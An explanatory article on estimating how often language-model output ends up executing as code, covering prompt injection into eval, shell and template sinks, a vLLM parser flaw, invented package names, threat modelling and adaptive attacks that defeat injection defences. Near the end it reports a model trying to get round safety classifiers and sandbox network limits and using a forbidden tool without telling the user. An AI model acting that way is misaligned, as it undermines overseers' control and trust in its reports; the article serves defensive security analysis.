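# Estimating the risk that a language model's output executes arbitrary code, and what it means for sandboxing

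## What counts as code execution through a model's output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its output, which can be a letter, a table or a computer program, affects a machine only when other software treats it as instructions. Some products do this on purpose, such as a coding assistant that writes a script and then runs it. In other products, a programming mistake has the same result, and anyone who can influence the model's output may then be able to take control of the computer running the product.

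Arbitrary code execution is the ability to run instructions of one's choice on someone else's machine. It is called remote code execution when the attacker works over a network. It is among the most serious results of a software flaw, because the injected instructions can usually read, change or delete whatever the flawed program can reach. A common defence is a sandbox, which limits the files, devices, networks and system functions that the code inside it can reach. How strong the sandbox should be seems to depend on how likely arbitrary code execution is. That likelihood is hard to establish for a language model because its internal workings are opaque, its output is partly random, and nobody can test it on every input.

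### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe a model as a function that maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. Generation is a loop. The software computes the distribution, draws one token from it at random, appends that token to the text so far, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The random draw is called sampling, and because of it the same prompt can give different answers on different occasions. The probability of a complete output y₁ … y_L, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

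Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the probability of a single output. The probability that the output falls into a dangerous class is the sum of the probabilities of every output in that class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^640 possible sequences of 128 tokens, far too many to list, so the sum has to be estimated or bounded.

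Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. The model's last layer gives every token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a step has only two candidates, a harmless token with probability 99.9% and a dangerous one with 0.1%, at T = 1. A temperature of T raises the odds between them at T = 1 to the power 1/T, so the dangerous token has a probability of about one in a million at T = 0.5 and about 3% at T = 2. A related setting, Top K, gives all but the K most probable tokens at each step a probability of exactly zero.

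These settings affect what a tester sees. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and observed no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. *CWE-1434*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a coding assistant that recommends software packages that do not exist. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer, but a small chance remains even at very low settings. At temperature 0, the software by convention always takes the most probable token. This removes the randomness, but a tester still has to find out which inputs lead to a dangerous output.

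The inference engine loads the model, runs the generation loop and parses the resulting tokens into text and tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to use an outside function. The harness is the program that gives the model its tools, passes on its tool calls and returns the results as new input. The model only assigns probabilities to tokens, so if its output runs as code, the engine, the harness or a later program that receives the output has run it.

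### The definition and its neighbours

The underlying weakness is older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-94* describes it as code injection: a program builds code partly from outside input and fails to neutralise the parts of that input that could change what the code does. One of its examples is a short Python script that asks the user for a list of numbers and adds them up. The script reads the list with eval, a function that runs a string as Python. A user who types numbers gets a sum, and a user who types a command to delete files loses the files in the current directory. The repair is to convert each item to an integer and reject whatever fails to convert. The call to eval is a sink, here meaning a point in a program where data can run as code. (MITRE uses the word more broadly, for any point where data meets an external component.)

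Putting a language model between the user and eval does not change where injected code executes. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the entry on unvalidated output from generative models, advises classifying a case as code injection when the output goes directly into a component that parses and executes code. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the security non-profit OWASP, makes a similar point: prompts can control what a model writes, so passing its output to another component resembles giving users indirect access to that component. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) observes that the model generates the malicious code, whereas on an ordinary website the attacker submits it. The attacker's own message may be plain English, so a filter that looks for code in user input can miss the attack.

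Arbitrary code execution means that a computer runs instructions chosen by an outside party or the model, beyond what the system's owner permitted. The model "chooses" instructions whenever its generated tokens determine them, whether or not it intends to. The usual security definition covers only instructions chosen by an attacker. This wider one also covers an agent that deletes the wrong directory by mistake, because the damage is the same and the same sandbox could have prevented it.

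Intended execution, in which a product runs model-written code because that is its purpose, falls outside the definition because it is permitted. The definition also excludes two other problems. The first is insecure code that a person later deploys. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warn that generated code may contain vulnerabilities or rely on outdated libraries. An attacker may eventually exploit such a flaw, but a developer has to accept the code first, so the likelihood depends on how well people review it. OWASP likewise separates output handling from overreliance, by which it means too much trust in the accuracy of what a model writes. The second problem is harmful text that no computer in the system executes, such as malware that a model prints at a user's request. Alt and colleagues treat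 this as misuse of a model that is performing its ordinary function.

Whether a non-existent package leads to code execution through a model's output can depend on who installs it. Alt and colleagues describe an attacker who asks a model to recommend packages, finds one that does not exist, and publishes malicious software under that name. A developer who gets the same recommendation and installs the package has relied on bad advice, but if a coding agent runs the install command itself, the model's output has led to arbitrary code execution.

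### Four systems

A chatbot whose text is only displayed has no intended sink, but the user's browser can become one. OWASP lists the case where a model returns JavaScript or Markdown that the browser interprets, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. MITRE records this flaw in a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked users' input but did not properly check the model's output. This counts as arbitrary code execution if an outside party determined the script, although the script can normally reach only the web page and the user's session, not the server. The term "display only" is accurate only when the interface encodes the output so that the browser shows markup as ordinary characters. A flaw in the inference engine could still expose the server.

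The clearest case is a calculator described by Alt and colleagues. Users type a math problem in words, the model writes code to solve it, and a web application runs the code and returns the result. An attacker can word the problem so that the model writes code that encrypts a connected database or sends back its contents. The owner permitted only arithmetic, but the sink accepts any program in the language, so every program that does more than arithmetic is a potential case of arbitrary code execution. MITRE lists real vulnerabilities of this kind. An evaluator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators would block these programs without any change to the model.

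A code interpreter product lets the model run code, typically Python, and the owner permits almost any program. Running code that a hostile user asked for is therefore a violation only if the code has an effect the owner has not permitted. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, names sandboxing as the developer's first priority and treats the model's refusal to run malicious code as an additional layer. It mentions attacks on the sandbox and the use of the sandbox to help attack other systems. A successful attack on the sandbox is a sandbox escape, in which code inside causes an effect outside that the rules were meant to prevent. Using the sandbox to help attack other systems may not require an escape if the rules allow network connections. The owner has to write down which effects are permitted, because otherwise nobody can say which runs count as violations.

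A coding agent with a shell, a program for giving commands to an operating system, is harder still to classify. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, notes that such agents may be able to execute commands on the hosting system, and that attackers seek remote code execution by routes including indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a command that deletes a folder is permitted if the user asked for a clean build, but is a violation if the request came from a sentence in a downloaded file. A classifier that sees only the command cannot tell these cases apart, because the text is the same in both. Any measured rate of arbitrary code execution for such an agent therefore depends on judging which commands were permitted,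 as well as counting them.

### Three quantities called "the probability"

The *rate per call* is the fraction of model calls that lead to the event. It depends on the input distribution, the assumed frequencies of the inputs the model will receive. If D(x) is the frequency of input x and p(x) is the probability of the event on that input, the rate is the weighted average

p = Σ D(x) × p(x)

Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt and study p(x) alone. They object that earlier work sampled prompts from datasets and so measured the randomness of the prompt rather than that of the model. Both quantities are legitimate, but an average over prompts doesn't show how the risk is spread among them. An average rate of one in a million can mean that every prompt carries that risk, or that one prompt in a million triggers the event every time. Ordinary users would produce the same number of events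 in both cases. In the second case, however, an attacker who finds the prompt succeeds on every attempt, so the average is no use for estimating the risk from that attacker.

The *chance of at least one event over a deployment* grows with the number of calls. If each call has the same probability p and the calls are independent, the chance that a given call passes without the event is 1 − p, and the chance that all N calls do so is (1 − p)^N. Hence

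P(at least one event in N calls) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of executing arbitrary code, the chance of it happening at least once in a million calls is about 63%. Over 100,000 calls it is about 9.5%, and over ten million it is above 99.99%. Keeping the chance over a million calls down to 1% would require a rate of about one in a hundred million per call. An agent can make dozens of calls for one task, so the number of calls may be much larger than the number of users or requests suggests.

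The chance of at least one event depends heavily on whether calls are independent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an update to the system made every call cause an event, and that otherwise no call does. The average rate per call is again one in a million, but so is the chance of at least one event, however many calls follow. Under any pattern of dependence, the chance cannot exceed N × p, the number of calls times the average rate per call. This limit is useful when the product is small (10,000 calls at one in a million give at most 1%) but uninformative once it reaches 1.

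The *degree of belief that an unknown flaw exists* is a different kind of number because it measures someone's uncertainty. A particular version of an inference engine either has an exploitable bug in its parser or does not, and calling that version again does not change this. If someone puts the probability of a bug at 10%, a code review or a new discovery can change that estimate.

Treating uncertainty about whether a flaw exists as a per-call rate gives large errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw exists, and that if it does, one call in 10,000 triggers it. The average rate is then one in 100,000 calls. If each of a million calls independently had that rate, the chance of triggering the flaw at least once would be more than 99.99%. The correct answer is about 10%, because a million calls will almost certainly trigger the flaw if it exists and cannot trigger it otherwise.

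### From input to damage

Four things have to happen before a model's output harms the machine outside the sandbox. An input arrives that can lead to a dangerous output (I), the output takes a dangerous form (D), a sink runs it (R), and the sandbox fails to contain it (F). The probability for one call is

P(damage) = P(I) × P(D | I) × P(R | I, D) × P(F | I, D, R)

where the bar means "given that". With invented values of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 2 and 1 in 1,000, the product is five in a billion.

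What counts as a dangerous form depends on the sink. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* gives examples in which the same output might become a web page, a shell command or a database query, and a string that is harmless in one may be destructive in another. The danger can also depend on how the output ends. Python rejects a whole program if a bracket at the end is unclosed, while a shell may already have run the earlier lines. Nazeri and colleagues' assumption that any continuation of a harmful beginning is also harmful is therefore reasonable for forbidden information but can fail for code.

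The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds even if the factors are not independent, but each factor must be conditional on the ones before it. If an engineer runs ordinary scripts in a sandbox and it fails once in a million runs, that rate does not measure the last factor, because the code that reaches the sandbox in an attack may be designed to break it. If the sandbox failed 1 time in 10 against such code, the product above would be a hundred times larger.

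The factors can also be different kinds of probability. P(I) and P(D | I) are often frequencies, at least when no attacker adapts to the system, but P(R | I, D) and P(F | I, D, R) may be degrees of belief about undiscovered flaws that all calls share. If they are, using the product in the repeated-trials formula repeats the error in the parser example.

The four systems differ in which factors keep the risk low. In the calculator, arbitrary code execution has already happened at R, and the sandbox only limits the damage. In the code interpreter, R is close to certain by design, so a violation depends on what the code can reach. In the chatbot that only displays text, a low P(R | I, D) keeps the product small, and its value mostly reflects how strongly one believes that the interface, the browser and the inference engine contain no undiscovered sink.

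## How generated text comes to run as code

Whether a model's output runs as code depends on the software that receives it. This can happen in five main ways: a product runs generated code by design, an application passes the output to an interpreter such as a shell, the output triggers a flaw in the inference engine's parser, a trusted program runs a file the model wrote earlier, or a person or agent installs a package whose name the model invented. Attackers usually start with prompt injection, although the last of these does not require it.

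### Tools that run code by design

In a code interpreter, the model produces a tool call whose argument is a program. The inference engine parses the call but does not normally run the function. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing*, documentation for a model-serving system, describes tool calling as returning arguments for the application to execute. The harness then passes the program to a Python process and returns the printed result to the model.

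P(R | I, D) is close to 1 by design, so the owner cannot lower it much without spoiling the product, but can decide where the program runs. A simple harness might run the program inside its own process with exec, a Python function that runs a string as code. The program could then read the harness's passwords and use its network connections. A harness that starts a separate process in a sandbox can withhold both. The model produces the same tokens in either case, so testing the model alone cannot reveal which design a product uses.

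A coding agent repeats this cycle many times. The output of one program, including any text it downloaded, becomes part of the input for the next. A program that the owner permitted can therefore bring in hidden instructions that lead to a violation a few steps later.

### Applications that pass output to an interpreter

Developers often want data from a model, such as a number or a search filter, but pass its output to a component that also accepts instructions. The calculator that runs model-written Python is one example. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong et al., 2026) describes a less obvious one in Langroid, a framework for building agents. One of Langroid's agents asked the model for a structured query plan and passed one field, meant for a calculation on a table, to an eval function in the data library pandas. An attacker who influenced that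 field might have been able to run commands on the host. Checking the plan's structure alone would not have caught the attack, because a malicious plan could have had the right structure.

Shells, template engines and databases can become sinks in the same way. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces how model output reaches these older web vulnerabilities.

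A shell is dangerous when a tool pastes an argument supplied by the model, such as a file name, into a command line, because the shell interprets certain punctuation marks in the argument as the start of another command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a case of this that the security firm Snyk documented in a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. If the tool passes the argument directly to the intended program, without a shell, the punctuation remains ordinary text.

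A template engine fills the gaps in a prepared page, the template, and many engines let a gap hold an expression that the server evaluates. One agent application passed the model's whole response to the engine as the template, so any expression in the response ran on the server. If the application had inserted the response into a fixed template as a value, the engine would have treated it as text.

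A database query is a program in a restricted language. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe one setup in which the LangChain framework prompts the model for a query in SQL, the usual database language, then extracts the query from the response and runs it. A request in plain English can then become a query that copies the whole table of users. The damage depends on what the database allows queries to do. Ma and colleagues examined a flaw in LlamaIndex, another framework, that let a model-written query create arbitrary files.

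The LlamaIndex flaw also illustrates why a repair should block the dangerous action itself. An automated repair agent wrote a filter for dangerous keywords, but it also blocked harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". The project's developers instead used a database feature that refuses the action however the query is worded. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model on flaws of this kind. Depending on the agent, 27% to 44% of failed repairs kept the software working but left some form of the attack open.

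For these tests, Ma and colleagues replayed fixed attack texts instead of calling a live model. This works because a sink processes text the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. A tester can therefore measure P(R | I, D) for a known sink without running a model.

The model affects how often an attack reaches the sink. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a web application and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. The attacks were meant to make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose, which is not code execution but follows a similar path through the model. Within the same application, susceptibility varied substantially between models. Replacing the model therefore changed P(D | I), but a flaw in the application made the attacks possible.

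### A flaw in the inference engine's parser

A product with no code interpreter and no unsafe shell calls can still run model output as code, because the inference engine has to parse that output before anything else can use it. This happened in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. Its developers added a parser for the coding model Qwen3-Coder in July 2025, according to *CVE-2025-9141*, a page on the flaw by the security company Wiz. The title is the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

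Qwen3-Coder writes its tool calls as tagged text. One tag names the function and others enclose each parameter's value, according to the documentation of EasyDeL, a separate library with a parser for the same format. The values are text, so the character "5" could stand for a number or a string. EasyDeL's parser looks up the type in the tool's definition and converts the value to match.

Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, another security company's analysis, describes the flaw. If the value did not have a standard type and the parser could not read it as JSON, a common data format, the parser passed it to Python's eval. Eval correctly turns the text "[1, 2]" into a list, but it also runs any Python expression an attacker supplies.

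The code ran inside the engine's own process, before the harness had received the tool call, so neither a sandbox around the tools nor a rule requiring the user to approve each call would have contained it.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists three conditions for reaching the eval call:

- The operator had enabled automatic tool calling.
- The operator had selected the Qwen3-Coder parser.
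- The parameter's type was undefined or unrecognised.

The attacker also needed valid access to the server and had to get the model to write the code as an argument to a tool call. The operator sets the first two conditions when starting the server. The third depends on the tool's definition, and vLLM's *Tool Calling* describes requests that include their own tool definitions. A user with direct access to the server could therefore probably have supplied a suitable definition, but a user of a chatbot built on it would have depended on the tools its developer had defined. According to the same documentation, vLLM enforces declared parameter types during generation only in some modes, so a declared type does not always limit what the parser receives.

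The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it. Wiz dates both the public disclosure and the patch to 20 August 2025. The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains the score: an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty and without any action from another user, and the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. Red Hat adds that the flaw is not rated critical because the attacker needs a valid login. Without the login requirement, the same formula would have given 9.8.

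A score of 8.8 reflects how bad an attack would be and how hard it is to carry out. None of its components measures how many servers meet the three conditions, or how often a model can be made to write the required argument, so the score cannot serve as a probability in the equation for damage.

Hugging Face's *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, a third party's copy of the parser, shows one way to repair it. It first tries to read the value as JSON. If that fails, it tries literal_eval, a Python function that accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. If that also fails, it keeps the value as a string, so text that would previously have run as a program is treated as an argument instead.

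Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's prompt gets the model to write the required argument one time in five. On an affected server that meets the conditions, each such argument runs, so the probability of execution is 20% per attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one execution is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. After the upgrade, the prompt still produces the argument one time in five, but the probability of execution through this path is zero. It was already zero on servers that ran an affected version with a different parser.

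The model is the same in all these cases, so tests of the model alone would give the same result. An operator who tested it in early August 2025 could have measured the one-in-five rate without learning that the parser contained a call to eval. They would have found the call by reading the parser's source code. The upgrade removes only this path, so the operator still assigns some probability to other flaws in the engine.

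### Files that a trusted program runs later

To write a file, a coding agent's model produces a tool call with a file name and some content, and the harness saves the content in the project folder. Nothing has run at this stage, and the user may well have asked for the file. Some of the content runs as code if a program outside the sandbox later opens the file and treats that part as instructions. That program normally has the user's permissions, which may be much wider than the agent's.

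In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a July 2026 report from the company Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel found boundary failures in four coding products. They concluded that the agent seldom had to break the sandbox directly, because it could write something that a trusted component outside the sandbox would later run or accept as safe.

The delay makes this route hard to measure. A test that stops when the agent finishes its task will record no execution, even if the file runs an hour later. If the user shares the project, the file may run on a colleague's computer, where nobody is monitoring the agent. The rate per call is still well defined, but the tester has to follow each file until it can no longer run.

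P(R | I, D) on this route also depends on installed software that is unrelated to the model. Two developers can therefore face different risks with the same agent and sandbox settings, and installing a new program can change the probability even if the model, harness and sandbox stay the same. A vendor that tests its agent on a clean machine will not observe this.

### Package names that the model invents

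Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker can publish malicious software there under a name a model has invented, as in the case Alt and colleagues describe. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to a reference in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

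The model's output contains only a name or an install command. When a person or an agent runs the command, the package manager fetches the package registered under that name. If an attacker published that package, their code can run during installation. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that the attacker never has to interact with the developer or the model's provider. A filter that scans the model's output for malicious code will find nothing, because the code comes from the registry.

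Spracklen and colleagues studied 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models used invented names, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, collected 199,840 answers and looked up the names in the live registries. Invented names accounted for 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model, and the one model with openly available weights no longer had a much higher rate than the others.

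These rates depend on what the researcher counts, which prompts they use, and how they check the package names. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention, at 5.0%, but the lowest rate per answer, at 2.2%, because it refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The choice of prompts mattered more. Across all five models, questions from the programming site Stack Overflow led to invented names in 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions, depending on the set, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for questions written by a language model. Churilov's earlier versions also used outdated package lists and counted some correct import statements as inventions. Correcting these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

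An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. Churilov found that about 1% of the names had been registered within six months, and that accidentally publishing a list of them had no detectable effect on the registration rate. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed, and one that someone registered with malware after the experiment. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several providers if the registry allows the name.

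Multiplying 4% by 1% to get one in 2,500 is not a sound way to estimate how often a package mention leads to an attacker's package. The 4% is a share of mentions, while the 1% is a share of distinct names, and some names come up far more often than others. An attacker would choose the common ones, which would raise the true figure, but many registrations may be innocent, which would lower it. The product also leaves out the probability that anyone installs the package.

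Checking that a package exists before installing it gives limited protection. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran 300 prompts through coding models on local machines and checked the package names with a PyPI lookup and a classifier trained on features of each package's name and registry entry. Half of the names they flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would have accepted them. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote the answer. The resulting rates exclude these lookalikes and may therefore understate how often a model recommends the wrong package. An attacker's package also passes the lookup as soon as the attacker registers the name.

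### What surveys of known flaws have counted

Surveys of published vulnerabilities give some idea of how common each route is, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers selected the cases.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects and found that 24 of the vulnerabilities, or 4.5%, were caused by a failure to check the model's output. The consequences included code execution, database injection and cross-site scripting. The researchers started with 4,157 reports from public databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. They limited these to projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, more than 30 reported issues and an update within the past year, removed duplicates and reports from before ChatGPT's release, and read the remaining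 597 by hand. About two thirds of the 529 came from huntr, so the sample partly reflects what its users chose to examine.

Ma and colleagues asked a narrower question: does the attack need the model at all? They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for the 230 open-source components listed on huntr. Five researchers traced the path from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation, and kept 116 cases for a dataset called LiLCVE. In 75 of these, the model played no part in the attack. A typical example is a malicious model file that runs code as soon as a program loads it, before the model has produced any text. In the other 41, the model was a necessary step:

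| How the model's output caused harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The application ran generated code or an expression | 20 |
| The application ran a generated database query | 7 |
| The model chose a tool or wrote its arguments | 7 |
| The interface displayed output unsafely | 4 |
| A parser or similar component mishandled output | 3 |

CVE-2025-9141 belongs in the last row. Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence, so 41 is probably an undercount for these components. Just over half of the 41 had a critical severity rating.

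Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as "gpt" and the names of common tools. They found 295 advisories, of which 260 concerned packages that implement language-model functions or often support them. Two researchers classified a random sample of 100 of these using OWASP's categories, and an advisory could belong to more than one. They assigned 12 to improper output handling, 18 to prompt injection and 20 to excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more autonomy or permissions than is safe. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of programming weakness, and most of the flaws belonged to familiar classes such as code injection and command injection.

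The share of flaws that involve model output is 4.5% in the first survey, 12% in the sample of advisories and 35% in LiLCVE (41 of 116). Much of this spread comes from different denominators. LiLCVE's share would have been 1.4% if Ma and colleagues had divided by all 2,888 records they collected. The definitions also differ, and the surveys may include some of the same flaws, so their counts should not be added together.

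A search limited to the code-injection class would also miss some relevant cases. The vLLM parser called eval on the model's output, but CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, classifies the flaw as deserialisation of untrusted data, which means turning outside text into program values without adequate checks.

Nearly half of the 41 model-dependent cases in LiLCVE involved running generated code or expressions, so a reviewer with limited time might start with calls to eval and exec. The random sample of advisories supports a slightly stronger inference, because 12 cases in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 20% for the share among all 260 advisories. This share covers only published advisories and does not measure how often any deployed system runs an attacker's code.

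Calculating a rate per deployment requires the number of deployments, which vulnerability databases do not record. The vLLM flaw is one entry however many servers used the affected parser, and the entry remains after all of them have upgraded. The databases also omit flaws that nobody has found or reported, and the surveys concentrate on open-source projects, so they provide little evidence about private software. A project with many entries may be badly written, or more people may have looked for flaws in it.

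Wang and colleagues came closer to a rate per deployment when they examined 63,243 language-model services reachable from the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. This figure covers vulnerabilities of every kind, including those that do not involve model output. A few popular projects accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. The figure also counts services that attackers could have exploited, which may be many more than they did exploit. Estimating the rate of arbitrary code execution through model output would require knowing how many deployments used each vulnerable version and configuration, for how long, and in how many of them the code ran.

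## Threat modelling: who controls what the model reads

Counts of published flaws show which routes to code execution exist in software generally, but not which are open in a particular product. Security engineers work that out with a threat model, a description of what needs protection, who might attack it, what the attackers control and where they can get in. For a product built on a language model, the risk depends heavily on whether outsiders can write any of the text the model reads.

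### Building the model

Take an assistant that answers questions by reading web pages and running Python. A user might ask it to find a city's population figures and plot them. The model requests the pages through a tool and writes a program, which the harness runs in a sandbox.

The analysis starts with the assets, which are whatever the owner would mind losing. Here they include the user's files, the passwords and access keys the harness holds, and the computer that hosts the service. The engineer then draws the data flows, all of which pass through the harness: the user's question, the model's tool calls, requests to websites, programs sent to the sandbox, and the pages and results that come back.

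A trust boundary is a line where data or control passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. The assistant has trust boundaries between the open web and the harness, between the model's output and the Python process, between the sandbox and its host, and between the model's supplier and the company that runs it. The model's input has no dependable boundary within it, because the harness joins the user's question and the fetched page into one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tell which tokens carry the user's authority. The engineer therefore has to treat the model's output as partly under the control of anyone who can write to a page it reads.

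The last list covers actors and what each controls, and it includes the user, website owners, people who can only post comments on someone else's site, publishers of Python packages, and the model's supplier. *LLM in the Middle* counts the origin of prompts and access to resources among the design choices that affect a system's security. If the assistant read only documents written by the company's own staff, most of the outsiders would drop off the list, even though the model would be the same.

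STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, helps to find threats at each component and data flow. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Text on a web page imitates a message from the user |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters the model file before the operator downloads it |
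| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | The logs do not show which page led to a command |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A program sends the user's files to a website |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A program uses up all the memory |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers the owner did not grant | Code in the sandbox takes control of the host |

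Arbitrary code execution usually falls under elevation of privilege in STRIDE, but a real attack may combine several STRIDE categories. For example, a spoofed message could lead to a program that discloses files. STRIDE does not show how threats combine, so engineers often draw an attack tree afterwards.

### An attack tree for the assistant

An attack tree, a method that the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. Some entries are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker must complete together. Suppose the goal is to run code of the attacker's choice on the host computer, outside the sandbox. Any one of three branches is enough:

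- A. Through the Python tool, which takes three steps:
  - the assistant reads a page that the attacker can write to
  - the model writes the attacker's program
  - the program escapes the sandbox
- B. Through the inference engine, which also takes three:
  - the assistant reads a page that the attacker can write to
  - the model writes the text that the attacker wants
  - that text triggers a flaw in the engine's parser
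- C. Through a package, which takes two:
  - the model's program installs a package that the attacker published
  - the package's code escapes the sandbox

The tree is useful even without numbers. A stronger sandbox helps with A and C but not B, because the engine runs outside the sandbox. Limiting the assistant to websites that the attacker cannot write to blocks A and B but not C.

Engineers can also attach a cost to each step. Suppose an attacker must spend $100 to get a page read, $1,000 to find wording that controls the model, $20,000 to find a parser flaw, $50,000 to find a sandbox escape and $500 to publish a convincing package. Adding the costs within each branch gives $51,100 for A, $21,100 for B and $50,500 for C, so a sensible attacker chooses B. Fixing the parser raises the attacker's lowest cost to $50,500, whereas doubling the cost of a sandbox escape would not raise it.

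Each step can have a probability, conditional on the steps before it, instead of a cost. For accidents, the branch probabilities combine into an overall probability. But an attacker compares the branches and picks one, so the overall probability depends on that choice as well as on the system.

### Four sources of a dangerous output

The same destructive program can result from an ordinary error, an outsider's prompt injection, tampering with the model, or the model pursuing a goal its operator did not set. Only some of these causes occur at a stable rate that can be estimated.

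A tester can estimate the frequency of ordinary errors by sampling past tasks. In an ordinary error, nobody chose the input to cause the failure. For example, a user asks for temporary files to be cleared and the model's program deletes the wrong folder. The frequency can shift if the model, harness or population of tasks changes. The rate of invented package names, for instance, differed by a factor of about two between programmers' own questions and questions written by a language model.

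Prompt injection has no comparable frequency. The number of dangerous outputs depends on how often attackers try, which they choose, and how well their attempts work, which they can improve. A product may go a year without an attack and then face thousands in an afternoon, so a year without incidents is weak evidence about the next one.

Tampering means someone alters the training data or the finished model file. The altered model could behave normally until its input contains a trigger phrase, and then write a harmful program. A given copy either has been tampered with or has not, so the probability that it has is a degree of belief. The person who planted the trigger can decide when it appears. Sampling ordinary prompts would probably not reveal the tampering, because a trigger of eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10^40 possible sequences. Records of where the file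 came from and who could have changed it are likely to be better evidence.

How often a model pursues an aim of its own is the hardest rate to estimate. The closest thing to a field measurement is in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model and found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, an earlier version of the model tried to use a workaround to search the web from inside a sandbox, but failed because the sandbox did not have the flaw the workaround required. In another, a nearly final version fetched a web page with a command-line tool that its instructions had ruled out, and did not tell the user.

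Anthropic describes these as attempts to achieve some version of the user's goal, so they are better evidence that the model uses forbidden methods than that it has aims of its own. They do show that such incidents can be counted, apart from any the monitoring missed, to give a rate for a given version in a given setting, but that rate may not hold elsewhere. A model with a hidden aim might behave well whenever its input looked like a test, or until it had an opportunity that no test had offered. Anthropic found internal signs that Opus 5 sometimes recognised a grader without mentioning it. Its behaviour under test could therefore differ from its behaviour in use, though these signs are not evidence of a hidden aim.

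### An attacker who adapts to the defence

The rate per call is an average over a fixed input distribution. An attacker who studies the defence first can send only the inputs that work best, which raises the rate close to the highest success probability the attacker can find.

Suppose a filter stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks, and the other ten succeed every time. A test that draws attacks at random from the list would correctly measure a 1% success rate for those draws. But an attacker who finds one of the ten can keep using it and succeed every time.

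*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make a model break its rules. Original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers repeatedly tried a prompt, scored the result and revised the prompt. Some attacks used automated search or reinforcement learning, and others relied on people. Against most of the defences, the success rate rose above 90%.

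Two of the defences rewrite the prompt to emphasise what the user asked for. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks got past them, but an adaptive search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the search program. On a selected group of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

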